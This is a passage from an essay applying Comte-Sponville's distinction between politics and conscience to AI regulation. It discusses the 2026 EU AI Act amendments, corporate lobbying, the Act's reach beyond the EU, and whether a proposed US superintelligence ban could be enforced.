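But a majority cannot settle facts. In June 2026 members of the European Parliament approved the amendments to the AI Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Their vote helped make nudification apps illegal, but whether the apps cause lasting psychological harm is a question of evidence. Likewise, Congress could define superintelligence however it wanted, but it could not decide by vote whether a particular model meets the definition.

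In practice, the work of experts and legislators is harder to separate. Under the new EU ban, a provider's safeguards are adequate if they follow the state of the art and either prevent the forbidden images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Specialists can report what the state of the art is and how far it reduces that likelihood. But how much reduction is sufficient depends on how many such images people are prepared to tolerate. If an official copies the answer from a technical report, the specialists have made a political choice. Parliament cannot settle every such case itself, but it can require officials to give their reasons and overrule them by changing the law.

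A vote does not make a law right. The AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, but using one to undress a colleague in a photograph without her consent was just as wrong the day before. The package that introduced the ban also gave companies 16 more months before the strict rules on hiring software apply. An applicant whom such software treats unfairly in the meantime has as good a moral complaint as one treated unfairly afterwards. Comte-Sponville argues that individuals cannot delegate their conscience, so no sovereign, not even the people, can judge for them. He thinks democracy could survive if citizens forgot this, but he asks what it would then be worth.

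Companies also help shape the rules that bind them, which is a problem for anyone who wants politics to control technology. In *Le solutionnisme technologique*, a study for the French research institute Ifri, Pajot (2025) argues that technology industry leaders present social problems as inefficiencies for technology to correct. If people saw unequal power or income behind those problems, they would look for political answers instead. Pajot thinks this outlook is spreading to governments, and he mentions the investor David Sacks, whom Donald Trump put in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy at the White House.

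The EU's 2026 regulation gives this worry some support. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. After stakeholders described the burden, the EU required companies only to support the development of this knowledge. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told entrepreneurs and engineers that it was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". But the same regulation also outlawed a type of product already on the market.

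In Comte-Sponville's terms, a parliament that obeys the market has fallen into liberal barbarism. Self-regulation would not solve this, because companies would then make the whole decision instead of influencing it. Legislation at least leaves a public record of what the EU softened and how many members voted for it. But if companies have enough influence over a legislature, its laws no longer limit them from outside, however they are worded. Comte-Sponville's scheme explains why that would be a failure of politics, but not how to prevent it, which would take measures such as rules on lobbying and party funding.

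### Developers in other countries

Companies can develop AI anywhere, which seems to make national law badly suited to controlling it. The EU partly addresses this by regulating access to its market. The AI Act binds any provider that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the provider is based, as well as foreign providers and deployers whose systems' output is used there. A California firm that scores tenants in Madrid therefore has to obey Article 5, which bans social scoring. The ban can protect people in the EU without being worldwide, though it does nothing for tenants in Los Angeles.

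A ban on superintelligence is different, because a system that could disempower humanity would threaten Americans wherever it was built. Marcus's objection to acting alone is strongest here, since if American companies stopped and others continued, the ban might only change who built superintelligence first. To address this, the bill commits the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls.

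There is little sign of such an agreement yet. Forkast reports that on 1 and 2 September 2026, just before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, all G20 members endorsed principles under which governments should avoid creating new regulators specifically for AI. An American ban could still delay superintelligence, since several leading developers are American. Whether the delay would do more good than harm depends mainly on whether other governments would use the time to join the ban or to catch up.

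### Whether an unenforceable ban is angelism

Comte-Sponville says that when politics overrides the logic of a lower order, angelism often takes the form of voluntarism, the belief that everything is possible if people want it enough. A legislature would make this mistake if it banned something nobody could detect or prevent and then considered the problem solved.

A ban is not angelism just because it is weakly enforced. Some offenders escape every law, and an authority that could act but does not is negligent rather than naive. The main problems with Article 5 in its first year were inaction and scattered responsibilities. Authorities can discover a good deal of social scoring, because rejected applicants can complain and employees can report their companies. It is harder to stop someone who generates intimate images with a freely available model on his own computer. The EU appears to recognise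 this, since the corrective measures it expects from a provider depend on how the provider distributes the system.

Some people would defend even an unenforceable ban as a public statement that a practice is wrong. On Comte-Sponville's account, that would give law the task of conscience without the penalty that law adds for people who feel no duty. Most of those who obeyed such a ban would have refrained anyway.

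The American bill provides for an agency to monitor advanced systems at every stage, so it does not rely on good intentions alone. But when inspectors find a data centre, they still have to determine whether the model inside it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. If no reliable test for this exists, the agency's will to enforce the ban cannot produce one. Congress would commit angelism if it passed the ban without the tests and inspectors needed to apply it. The mere possibility that some developer might evade the ban would not make it angelism.
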